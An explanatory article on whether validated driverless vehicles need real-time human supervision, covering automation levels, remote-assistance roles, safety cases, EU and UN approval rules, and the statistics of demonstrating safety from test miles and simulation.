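# Human Supervision of Validated Driverless Vehicles

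## What is meant by supervision and by a validated vehicle

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer drives, with nobody at the wheel. The best known are robotaxis, such as those of the American company Waymo, but some driverless vehicles carry goods. Before such a vehicle goes into service, its maker gathers evidence that it drives safely enough, and an authority may examine that evidence before allowing the vehicle onto public roads. Even after approval, the law may require a person to watch from inside the vehicle or at a screen, require only someone the vehicle can call, or leave the matter to the company. Whether the evidence can replace a person watching in real time is mainly a question about safety, but it is also partly about words, because people on opposite sides often mean different things by "supervision" and "validated".

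### The driving task and the levels of automation

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016. Its basic unit is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding to what appears, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel.

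*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses the same list and adds time scales. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, take milliseconds, and tactical ones, such as choosing a lane, take seconds. A remote worker who opens a video feed only after a call comes in may help a stopped vehicle choose a lane, but cannot brake for a hazard already in front of it.

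An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, weather, times and road types in which it is designed to operate. An ODD can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle confined to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Every condition must hold at once, so a vehicle on the right road in the wrong weather is outside its ODD.

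SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives with varying amounts of help. From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. Levels 3 to 5 differ in what happens when the system cannot continue, either because something has failed or the vehicle is leaving its operational design domain (ODD).

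- At Level 3, the ADS issues a request to intervene, and a person who has been ready for that request takes over. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime.
- At Level 4, the ADS deals with the problem itself and can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.
- At Level 5, the ADS does the same but has no ODD limits: it can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

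A Level 4 vehicle therefore needs no human to reach a safe stop. A fallback is needed after a failure or when the vehicle leaves its ODD, and at Level 4 the ADS must handle both cases with no expectation that a user will step in. SAE International classifies a feature as Level 3 if it relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a Level 4 feature is designed to work without a human. Showing that a given vehicle can do so requires evidence. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level, and that a feature does not lose its level merely because it performs badly. A prototype with a Level 4 feature counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to take the wheel. The definition also does not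 cover rare catastrophic failures, such as the loss of backup power, that disable the ADS altogether.

It is also difficult to say what counts as a safe stop, because the standard allows a vehicle to stop in its own travel lane. After Waymo vehicles stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in San Francisco, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. It argued that a vehicle that pauses in a live lane to await remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3. If that is right, determining a robotaxi's level requires knowing what it does while it waits.

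### Who does what

A person can be involved with a driverless vehicle in several ways, and the most useful distinction is between monitoring and what SAE International calls receptivity. Someone who hears a fire alarm and gets up was receptive to the alarm, but need not have been monitoring it. A safety driver monitors, sitting in the vehicle and watching the road in order to take over, while someone on call at a desk only has to be receptive.

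Remote work is harder to classify. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing terminology in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* and found writers using one term for different tasks and different terms for the same task. They propose classifying remote work by which part of the vehicle's software receives the human's input. An ADS first senses its surroundings, then plans a movement, then acts by sending commands to the steering, brakes and throttle. If the vehicle uses the human's input only in sensing or planning, the human is a remote assistant and the ADS is still driving. If the input goes straight to the acting stage, the human is a remote driver.

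A remote worker's equipment does not determine whether the work is remote driving or remote assistance. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and a remote worker who has a steering wheel and pedals. The worker "drives" over the shadow, but the vehicle's software uses this input only as information that the shadow is harmless. This is remote assistance, even though an observer would call it driving.

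The table sets out the main roles, following SAE International, Shi and colleagues, and *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares the terms used in many legal systems.

| Role | What the person does | When | Who starts the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watches from inside the vehicle and takes over the driving | Throughout the trip | Usually the safety driver |
| Remote driver | Steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance | For a difficult stretch, or a whole trip | The ADS by a request, or the remote driver |
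| Remote assistant | Gives information, advice or permission while the ADS drives | When an event calls for it | Usually the ADS; sometimes the assistant |
| Remote monitor | Observes data from one or many vehicles and alerts others | While on watch | The monitor |
| Fleet dispatcher | Puts a vehicle into service by switching on its ADS | Before a trip | The dispatcher |

One employee may fill several of these roles in a single shift. Shi and colleagues would remove the remote monitor from the list because they treat monitoring as part of assisting or driving. They argue that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. The role still has its own row here because a law can require someone to watch a vehicle without giving that person any means of moving it.

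### One blocked lane

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying one passenger down a narrow two-way street. Road workers have set out cones in an odd pattern across its lane, and it can only get past by crossing the centre line.

With no human involved, the ADS may find a way around the obstruction by itself. If it cannot, it stops. Nobody is hurt if the system works as designed, but the passenger is stranded and the stopped vehicle becomes a second obstruction in the street. The definition of Level 4 guarantees a safe stop but not that the trip will continue. SAE International gives continuing the trip as the purpose of remote assistance.

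A safety driver watches the road from the start of the trip. On seeing the cones, perhaps before the ADS has reacted, the safety driver takes the wheel, steers past them and switches the ADS back on. A remote driver does the same from a desk, by video, usually after the vehicle has stopped and sent a request.

The vehicle sends the remote assistant a question. In a nearly identical case described by Waymo (2024), the vehicle contacts an agent to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. An assistant may also mark out a path round the obstruction, as in one of SAE International's examples. Either way, the ADS plans and carries out the movement, and it should still brake for an oncoming cyclist. A remote monitor would notice that the car had not moved for some minutes and tell a colleague. The dispatcher, who put the car into service that morning, might send another one for the passenger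 but has no part in getting the first car past the cones.

If the assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable when the ADS has detected an object there, the vehicle may leave its ODD and may then fail to avoid something it should. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that the assistant has to watch continuously until the manoeuvre is over. This makes an assistant who was only on call a real-time supervisor for perhaps half a minute.

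People disagree about whether the assistant in this story is driving. Waymo has described its remote staff's contribution as "just one additional input" to the ADS. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one computer input among many for decades, and that supplying one input can be enough to make someone a driver. The criterion of Shi and colleagues partly answers this objection, because a pedal signal is a command about motion, whereas the ADS can check an assistant's advice and reject it. But an outsider cannot tell from the control room whether the software is able to reject bad advice, so Koopman's worry is reasonable wherever the company has not shown that it can.

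The ADS might instead misread the cones, mistake the closed lane for an open one, and drive on towards a trench. The vehicle would send no request, because the ADS would have detected no problem, and an assistant who waits for requests would hear nothing until after the crash. Only a person who was already watching would have any chance of preventing it. How good that chance is is a separate, empirical question.

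### Four possible rules

A legislature that wanted to say something about people and driverless vehicles could choose among four rules:

- a person in each vehicle, able to take over;
- a person who watches each vehicle remotely, all the time it is driving;
- a person on call for many vehicles, who responds when one of them needs help;
- no human role prescribed, so that the company decides whom to employ.

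Real-time supervision, in the strict sense, means that a person continuously watches a vehicle or its surroundings and is ready to intervene at once. Only rules that put a person in each vehicle or assign a remote watcher to each one require it. Keeping staff on call is a different arrangement and has a different cost. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, which implies that each agent serves many vehicles. Companies that want their passengers to arrive have their own reasons to hire assistants, even where no rule prescribes the role.

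In ordinary usage, all of this is called supervision. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) calls Waymo's remote assistants "supervisors" but explains that they do not directly control the cars. Official titles are no more reliable. Germany's "technical supervisor" generally does not have to watch continuously, as Shi and colleagues point out, while the "safety supervisor" in Chinese test rules must monitor the vehicle and take over when necessary, according to *Automated Driving Roles*. SAE International defines "supervise" only for drivers using Level 1 and Level 2 features, but also uses the word in passing for test drivers of Level 4 prototypes.

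Much of the dispute about mandatory supervision comes from confusing the four rules. A company that points to its staff on call has not answered a critic who wants someone to catch the mistakes that the ADS fails to detect. Likewise, evidence that bored safety drivers stop paying attention is not an argument against keeping an assistant available. It helps to ask which of the four rules a proposal would impose and which failure the person is meant to handle.

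### What "validated" covers

Validation is the evidence, gathered before deployment, that an ADS is safe enough for its ODD, but it does not prove that the ADS is safe. Manufacturers commonly set out this evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. The evidence applies only to a particular product in particular conditions. Under the European Commission's rules, an authority approves a vehicle type with a given ADS design, and an identification number records which software is relevant to that approval. Tests of a robotaxi on city streets in dry weather do not show how it handles snow. If an update changes how it drives, the old test results no longer describe the vehicle on the road.

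Approved vehicles still carry some risk. The approval rules prohibit "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as an overall risk to occupants and other road users higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. If human taxi drivers caused ten injuries over some distance, an ADS that caused nine of equal severity over the same distance on the same streets would meet this standard. Because the standard concerns overall risk, an ADS could apparently also meet it while doing worse than a human in some rare situations, provided that it did enough better elsewhere. A supervisor might seem most useful in those rare situations. The regulation also leaves EU member states free to regulate how approved vehicles operate in traffic, so they can still require supervision of an approved vehicle.

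Finally, an authority's validation may already cover people as well as the vehicle. The European Commission provides for a "remote intervention operator" where the manufacturer's safety concept calls for one. This operator may, for instance, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive. Remote intervention can also be part of an ADS's strategy for handling failures or the limits of its ODD. If the manufacturer's safety case relies on such staff, the approval covers the vehicle and the staff together and does not support running the vehicle without them.

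## How a driverless vehicle is validated before it is put on the road

To validate a driverless vehicle, manufacturers usually first describe the conditions in which the automated driving system (ADS) will drive. They then list what could go wrong there, decide how much risk is acceptable, and turn the dangers into test scenarios. The results go into a safety case, which an authority or another assessor examines before the vehicle enters service. If a test fails, the engineers may have to return to an earlier step and change the design or narrow the conditions.

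### Conditions, hazards and acceptable risk

The operational design domain (ODD) comes first because everything later refers to it. For the robotaxi that encountered the cones, it might be one district of a city, on streets with a limit of up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow. Leaving out snow means the manufacturer doesn't have to test in snow. However, the manufacturer must show that the robotaxi detects when snow begins to fall and can stop safely, because the European Commission requires an ADS to recognise the limits of its ODD and to anticipate leaving it.

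Next, engineers look for hazards. Some come from faults, such as a camera failure. Others arise when every part is working, for example because the camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun or because a passenger misuses the vehicle. Engineers start from a harmful event, such as entering a closed lane, and trace its possible causes. They also take each component and work out what would happen if it failed.

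ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the harm that a vehicle can cause without malfunctioning. Developers following the standard sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Once a developer knows that low sun hides pedestrians, it can add a different sensor or suspend the service at those hours. Developers can't write tests for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they search for them, for example by driving long distances in ordinary traffic, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some unknown scenarios will always remain, which is a good reason to have a person on watch who might notice a danger that no engineer had imagined.

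How much remaining risk is acceptable is partly a political choice. The EU bans "unreasonable risk", which it defines by comparison with manually driven vehicles. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such a rule more concrete. Regulators can give manufacturers metrics and checklists, or they can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. The EU regulation relies mostly on its definition, and Annex II leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer must consider accident data where they exist, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of technology.

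A footnote in Annex II gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation when an ADS enters the market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use a different metric if it can show that the result is equally free of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change this footnote or the definition of unreasonable risk.

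A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving twelve hours a day, would drive about 4.4 million hours a year, with one death expected roughly every two and a quarter years. At an average of 30 km/h, ten million hours is 300 million kilometres, far more than a developer could normally drive in tests before launch, so most of the evidence has to be indirect.

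The assessment rules in Annex III limit how far good driving in some situations can make up for poor driving in others. The manufacturer must meet an overall target and also show that the ADS does not raise the risk, compared with manual driving, in any safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that handles junctions very well but roadworks badly should therefore fail, as long as roadworks are included among the scenarios.

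The new UN rules on automated driving set a different benchmark, a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, argues that this is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Members of the public who took part in research for the department often found the phrase "competent and careful" ambiguous, and regulators have not settled its meaning either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a proposal for the official UN guidance would let manufacturers compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, without presuming that any of these is better. Under that proposal, two manufacturers could justify different thresholds for the same street.

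### Scenarios and tests

A scenario is a sequence of events the ADS has to handle. EU rules distinguish nominal scenarios, which make up ordinary driving, critical scenarios, such as a sudden obstacle in heavy rain, and failure scenarios, in which the vehicle or the ADS fails. Manufacturers find scenarios by analysing recorded traffic and asking experts what could go wrong. They must also cover every scenario in the regulation's minimum set that applies to their ODD.

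One prescribed scenario concerns a vehicle that cuts in ahead. The ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment, assuming that neither vehicle changes speed, is at least

*t = v / 2b + r + d / 2*

Here *v* is the speed at which the ADS vehicle is closing on the other, *b* is its maximum deceleration, *r* is the time the ADS needs to start emergency braking, and *d* is the time the brakes need to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance, *v*²/2*b*, divided by the closing speed. For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes that *b* is 6 m/s², *r* is 0.1 seconds and *d* is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the vehicle has to brake more gently, so the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds.

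The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The regulation allows for the possibility that a crash is unavoidable if the vehicle is closer than the threshold. At up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace, but if something hides the pedestrian, the ADS only has to reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

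No manufacturer could sensibly rely on a human supervisor to meet this requirement, because people react too slowly. Elsewhere, the regulation uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for traffic with the right of way. If the cut-in threshold were calculated with that figure instead of 0.1 seconds, it would rise from 1.64 to 3.04 seconds at 60 km/h.

Manufacturers test the scenarios in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. For the blocked lane, engineers can move each simulated cone in half-metre steps and run thousands of layouts overnight. On a track, they can check whether the real sensors detect the cones and whether the brakes work on a wet surface, and they can send a dummy worker into the vehicle's path. On public roads, the vehicle encounters roadworks as road crews leave them. A safety driver normally sits in the vehicle at this stage, and when that person takes over, developers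 can simulate what the ADS would have done without the intervention.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Because test results alone do not show that a vehicle is safe, a safety case connects them to that conclusion through claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the ADS recognises closed lanes". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as the results of ten thousand simulated encounters with cones. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, it would have to show that the simulated cones are laid out like those on the city's streets and look similar to the sensors. A safety case breaks large claims into smaller ones until evidence can settle them.

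A manufacturer could support the top claim that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk when roadworks block its lane with an argument that relies on remote assistance or with one that does not.

| Version | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| With remote assistance | The ADS recognises a lane it cannot pass, stops and calls an assistant | Track tests and simulations with many layouts of cones; road logs that list every missed or late call |
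| With remote assistance | An assistant answers within a minute and gives sound advice | Staffing plans; response times at the busiest hours; results of the assistants' training |
| With remote assistance | A late, missing or wrong answer puts nobody in danger | Tests with the connection cut; tests in which the assistant proposes a path through a worker and the ADS refuses it |
| Without remote assistance | The ADS recognises a blocked lane and goes round only where this is safe | The same tests of recognition; tests of passing with oncoming traffic |
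| Without remote assistance | Where it cannot pass, the ADS turns round or parks out of the traffic by itself | Track and road trials of these manoeuvres, with a count of the attempts that ended in the lane |
| Without remote assistance | The few vehicles still stuck in the lane add little risk while they wait for a recovery crew | Arrival times of crews; crash data on stationary vehicles; a list of streets the service avoids |

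The vehicle must meet different requirements under the two arguments. Suppose an assistant gets a stuck robotaxi moving in one minute, a recovery crew takes thirty, and the risk of being hit from behind grows in proportion to the wait. One stop without an assistant is then as risky as thirty with one. To match the version with remote assistance, the ADS in the version without it must move the vehicle out of the lane on its own in 29 of every 30 such cases.

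If a manufacturer's safety argument relies on remote assistance, sending the assistants home at night would remove the evidence for the sub-claim about response times, and the top claim would lose its support. A manufacturer whose argument doesn't rely on remote assistance may still employ assistants so that passengers reach their destinations, but its safety argument would hold without them. A rule requiring assistants would add little to the safety that this second manufacturer had already shown.

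Neither version includes anyone who watches the vehicle continuously. Both start from the claim that the ADS recognises the blocked lane. Suppose the tests disprove this claim because, in one encounter out of 500, the vehicle mistakes the closed lane for an open one and drives in. The vehicle would not call an assistant, so the manufacturer would have to improve the ADS, keep the vehicle away from roadworks, or have a person watch it. A safety case can therefore make real-time supervision necessary, but the manufacturer would then need evidence of how often real people notice the mistake and stop the vehicle in time.

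EU approval rules treat remote staff similarly. If the ADS depends on remote capabilities, the manufacturer's scenarios must include failures of those capabilities, and its hazard analysis must cover lost connections and problems with the operator. The operating manual, which the authority attaches to the approval certificate, must state whether safe operation needs an on-board or remote operator. The rules guarantee access to the manual only for owners, operators and the relevant authorities.

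The staff may also work for a different company from the vehicle's manufacturer. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering firm, describes separate safety cases for the manufacturer and the operator, and separate approvals for the vehicle type and for its deployment in a particular environment. Although the manufacturer can prove that the ADS calls for help, only the operator can prove that someone answers. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from an industry consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, likewise sets out claims for a transport service as well as for the vehicle's parts.

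### Standards for safety cases, and Aurora's example

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human intervention. It requires a safety case that spans the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of people around it. The standard lists many topics and pitfalls, and the developer must deal with each or explain why it does not apply, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests. The developer must also choose measurements that would show after deployment if a claim in the case is false, and submit the case to independent assessment. Koopman, who disputes Waymo's description of its remote staff, was the main author of the original draft.

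The technical specification ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of an ADS. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it applies to Level 3 and Level 4 features and covers safe design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment. It is broader than ISO 21448, which focuses on hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/TS 5083 exempts any ADS already in operation or under development when it was published, which includes most robotaxis now on the road.

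The American company Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the framework of its safety case. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five claims support it:

- The vehicle is proficient: it drives safely when everything works.
- The vehicle is fail-safe: it remains safe when something breaks.
- The company keeps improving: it finds safety problems and corrects them.
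- The vehicle is resilient: it copes with foreseeable misuse and with events that nobody can avoid.
- The company is trustworthy: its management and safety culture justify confidence in the rest.

Two of the five claims concern the company more than the truck, because the reliability of the evidence depends on the organisation that produced it. The public framework contains the claims but little of the evidence, so an outsider can judge whether Aurora has chosen sensible claims to prove but not whether it has proved them.

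In April 2025, Aurora declared its safety case complete for a route between Dallas and Houston and began running trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put an observer in that seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its safety case did not depend on having an observer.

### Assessment and approval

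An EU approval authority spot-checks the manufacturer's work rather than repeating it. It checks that the argument is understandable and logical, that the validation plans are robust, and that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe. The manufacturer submits a formal documentation package but may keep its confidential analyses, including the hazard analysis, on its own premises for the authority to inspect. The authority then has the vehicle tested on a track and in real traffic. Testers simulate faults by sending false signals to individual components, and they test situations such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator.

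The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the processes and training the company uses to manage safety from design to decommissioning. A certificate for this system lasts at most three years. Once the authority is satisfied, it treats the remaining risk as acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the life of the ADS.

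The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two share a technical foundation, but an approval authority reviews the safety case under the regulation, while an assessor designated by each country reviews it under the template.

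Both instruments require a safety management system, credible test environments, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes the draft template, reports that independent auditors from inside and outside the company must periodically examine the management system. Authorities judge whether the simulations, tracks and road tests are suitable for the claims based on them, and may demand demonstrations or further tests. The performance requirements are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", with no figure for how often a manufacturer may fail to meet it.

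The drafters chose to rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group (meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). Assessors also run some tests of their own to confirm the safety case. They choose scenarios to fit the vehicle's ODD and the manufacturer's claims, and may run them in simulation, according to a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

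Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have opted out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported at the time of the vote that the rules should take effect sooner, in about a month.

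The template has no comparable date. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the forum's vote establishes the text, and each country then begins its own process for adopting some or all of it. A country that cannot adopt the template must explain why in writing, but the template does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into national law.

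### Who checks the manufacturer's argument

The company that wants to sell the vehicle writes the safety case. It chooses the claims, selects the evidence and, under EU rules, sets its own acceptance criteria. People who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find reasons why it is, even when they are honest. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared and checked it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

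Defenders of the method reply that only the manufacturer knows the system well enough to write the case, and that with a fixed test, a manufacturer could tune its vehicle to pass a published list of scenarios without making it safer anywhere else. Fixed tests work best where the conditions are narrow. When the European Commission amended its rules in 2026, it made approval authorities responsible for setting pass and fail criteria for cars that park themselves, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h. A city with cyclists, roadworks and ambulances presents too many situations for such a list to cover. This is a good reason to keep safety cases, but it also makes the quality of the outside assessment more important.

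HORIBA MIRA concedes that full safety cases "may be impractical to scrutinise" and proposes giving regulators a shorter report. An assessor who reads this shorter report relies on the manufacturer to decide what to leave out. Audits are also limited, because checking that a process exists is easier than checking that it works. For example, GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed change to the UN guidance that would replace a sentence about actively developing staff competence with a reference to the "existence and maintenance" of training plans.

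The regulation also has gaps. The UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, in a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a weak assessment in one affects the others. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that only receive an approval, and the UK's representative answered that they apply only to those that grant one, according to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, similarly objected that the draft EU rules relied on an audit to check that a vehicle can follow another country's traffic rules, and wanted tests on that country's roads.

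In the EU, approval authorities may test any of the performance requirements themselves, and they can refuse approval if a manufacturer withholds what they need. A determined authority with good engineers could find serious weaknesses. An authority with few engineers has the same written powers, however, and an approval certificate does not show how thoroughly the vehicle was examined. The weight an approval carries therefore depends on which authority granted it, although this does not prove that a human supervisor would catch what the assessors missed.

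### Simulators and neural networks

Simulation supplies much of the evidence about rare and dangerous events, so errors in the simulator carry over into the safety case. A simulated wet road may have too much grip, or a simulated pedestrian may always walk at a steady pace. EU rules require the manufacturer to define what the simulator is for, show that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and compare its results with physical tests. If a car on the track stops from 50 km/h in 20 metres and the simulated car stops in 16, the engineers must correct the model or limit what they conclude from it. Manufacturers also may not use simulation in place of the physical tests that the rules require.

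A simulation can be compared with a physical test only where such a test exists, but manufacturers need simulation most for situations they cannot safely stage. A model that predicts braking accurately may still be wrong about how a frightened child moves. Careful developers vary their assumptions and leave a margin for error, but regulators have not agreed on how large the margin should be. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, participants at a recent UN workshop on virtual testing listed uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues, along with levels of credibility and the qualifications authorities need to judge a simulator.

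End-to-end neural networks raise a more basic difficulty. In a conventional ADS, separate parts of the software detect objects, predict their movement, and plan the vehicle's path. Engineers can test each part and, after a crash, investigate which one failed. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model from perception to decision, and the model learns from examples of driving rather than following written rules. In a paper for the UN working group, Japan notes that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. The paper also describes them as black boxes because outsiders can see little of how they decide, may be unable to reproduce a result, and have trouble finding the cause of an accident.

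The safety case for either a conventional or an end-to-end system needs evidence that the ADS recognises a closed lane. A conventional system produces an output equivalent to "lane closed", which engineers can compare with the street. An end-to-end network may produce only a path. If the path goes round the cones, the network may have recognised the closure, or it may have followed the car in front. The EU rules also require a description of how each input affects the behaviour of the ADS, which is hard to provide in useful detail for a network that takes in millions of pixels. Correcting one error usually means retraining the model, which can change how it drives in places where earlier tests found no problem.

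An authority could assess a network by watching how it drives, much as examiners license human drivers without inspecting their brains. An examiner can take a great deal for granted about any adult who passes a short test, for instance that the person knows what a child is and will not mistake one for a plastic bag. Nobody can assume this of a network, so tests of its behaviour have to cover far more ground. A developer can also add a separate, conventional program that checks each planned path and rejects any that would hit something. The safety case can then rely on this simpler program, although it may miss the same objects as the network if it uses the same sensors.

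Regulators have only begun to work on this. Japan proposes to identify the issues, decide whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. The Netherlands instead proposes an "AI management system", under which authorities would examine how a company handles training data, tests its models and controls changes. It would not require special tests for AI products or a new approval for each updated model. This would suit software that changes every few weeks, but authorities would be vouching for a company's methods, not for how a particular version drives. The final drafts of the working group's amendments to the UN rules are due by January 2029, according to its timetable in GlobalAutoRegs.

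## How much safety the test and crash figures can establish

Safety cases depend on indirect evidence because almost no developer can drive enough miles before launch to measure how often its vehicles would kill someone. A short calculation gives the number of miles needed and shows how much anyone can learn from the several hundred million miles that Waymo's robotaxis have driven since launch with nobody at the wheel.

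### Miles without a death

Suppose that a vehicle has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that each crash is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then exp(−λ*n*). If testers drive *n* miles and nobody dies, they cannot conclude that λ is zero, but they can rule out any rate so high that a clean record would have been unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at a probability of 5%. Solving exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* = 2.996, so the highest rate still consistent with the clean record is very nearly

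*λ = 3 / n*

This is the rule of three: with no events in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The American traffic death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, testers would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this argument in *Driving to safety* and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a vehicle goes on sale.

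A vehicle twice as safe as human drivers could also easily fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need 435 million miles in total. Measuring the death rate to within 20% either way would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the most demanding comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

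Showing that driverless vehicles meet the indicative EU criterion of one death in ten million hours requires 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving twelve hours a day would take almost seven years to reach that total. At 30 km/h, they would cover 900 million kilometres, or about 560 million miles.

Lesser harms are much easier to measure because they are more common. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles on a city's streets, a driverless vehicle needs less than a million miles without an injury crash to show that it is no worse. A developer can therefore have strong evidence about injuries but almost no direct evidence about deaths.

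### What simulation saves, and what it assumes

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles of city driving. A test fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter 3,000 such children, but a simulator can produce 3,000 encounters overnight. If the simulated vehicle hits nobody, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than one in 1,000 encounters. Multiplying that rate by the frequency of encounters gives at most one such collision per 100 million miles.

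The calculation needs the right frequency for the city. The 3,000 runs must be a fair sample of the ways children actually run into the road, and the simulated sensors and brakes must behave like the real ones. Developers must also assume their list of dangerous situations is complete, which a simulator cannot test because it contains only what its makers put in.

Road driving can provide an upper limit on how often dangerous situations missing from the list arise. If testers drive ten million miles without meeting one, such situations probably arise no more than three times in ten million miles. If one in 30 of them would end in a death, the unlisted situations would cause at most one death per 100 million miles. The testers would have reached this limit with ten million miles of driving instead of hundreds of millions. But the figure of one in 30 is an assumption, and their test miles provide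 no evidence for it.

Simulation can show that a vehicle is unsafe more reliably than it can show that one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan track. The system showed only six of 14 driving competencies and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unidentified unsafe situations. A vehicle with that crash rate could be safe only if the simulator were very inaccurate. But if a vehicle hardly ever crashes in simulation, a modest error in the simulator could hide most of its real risk.

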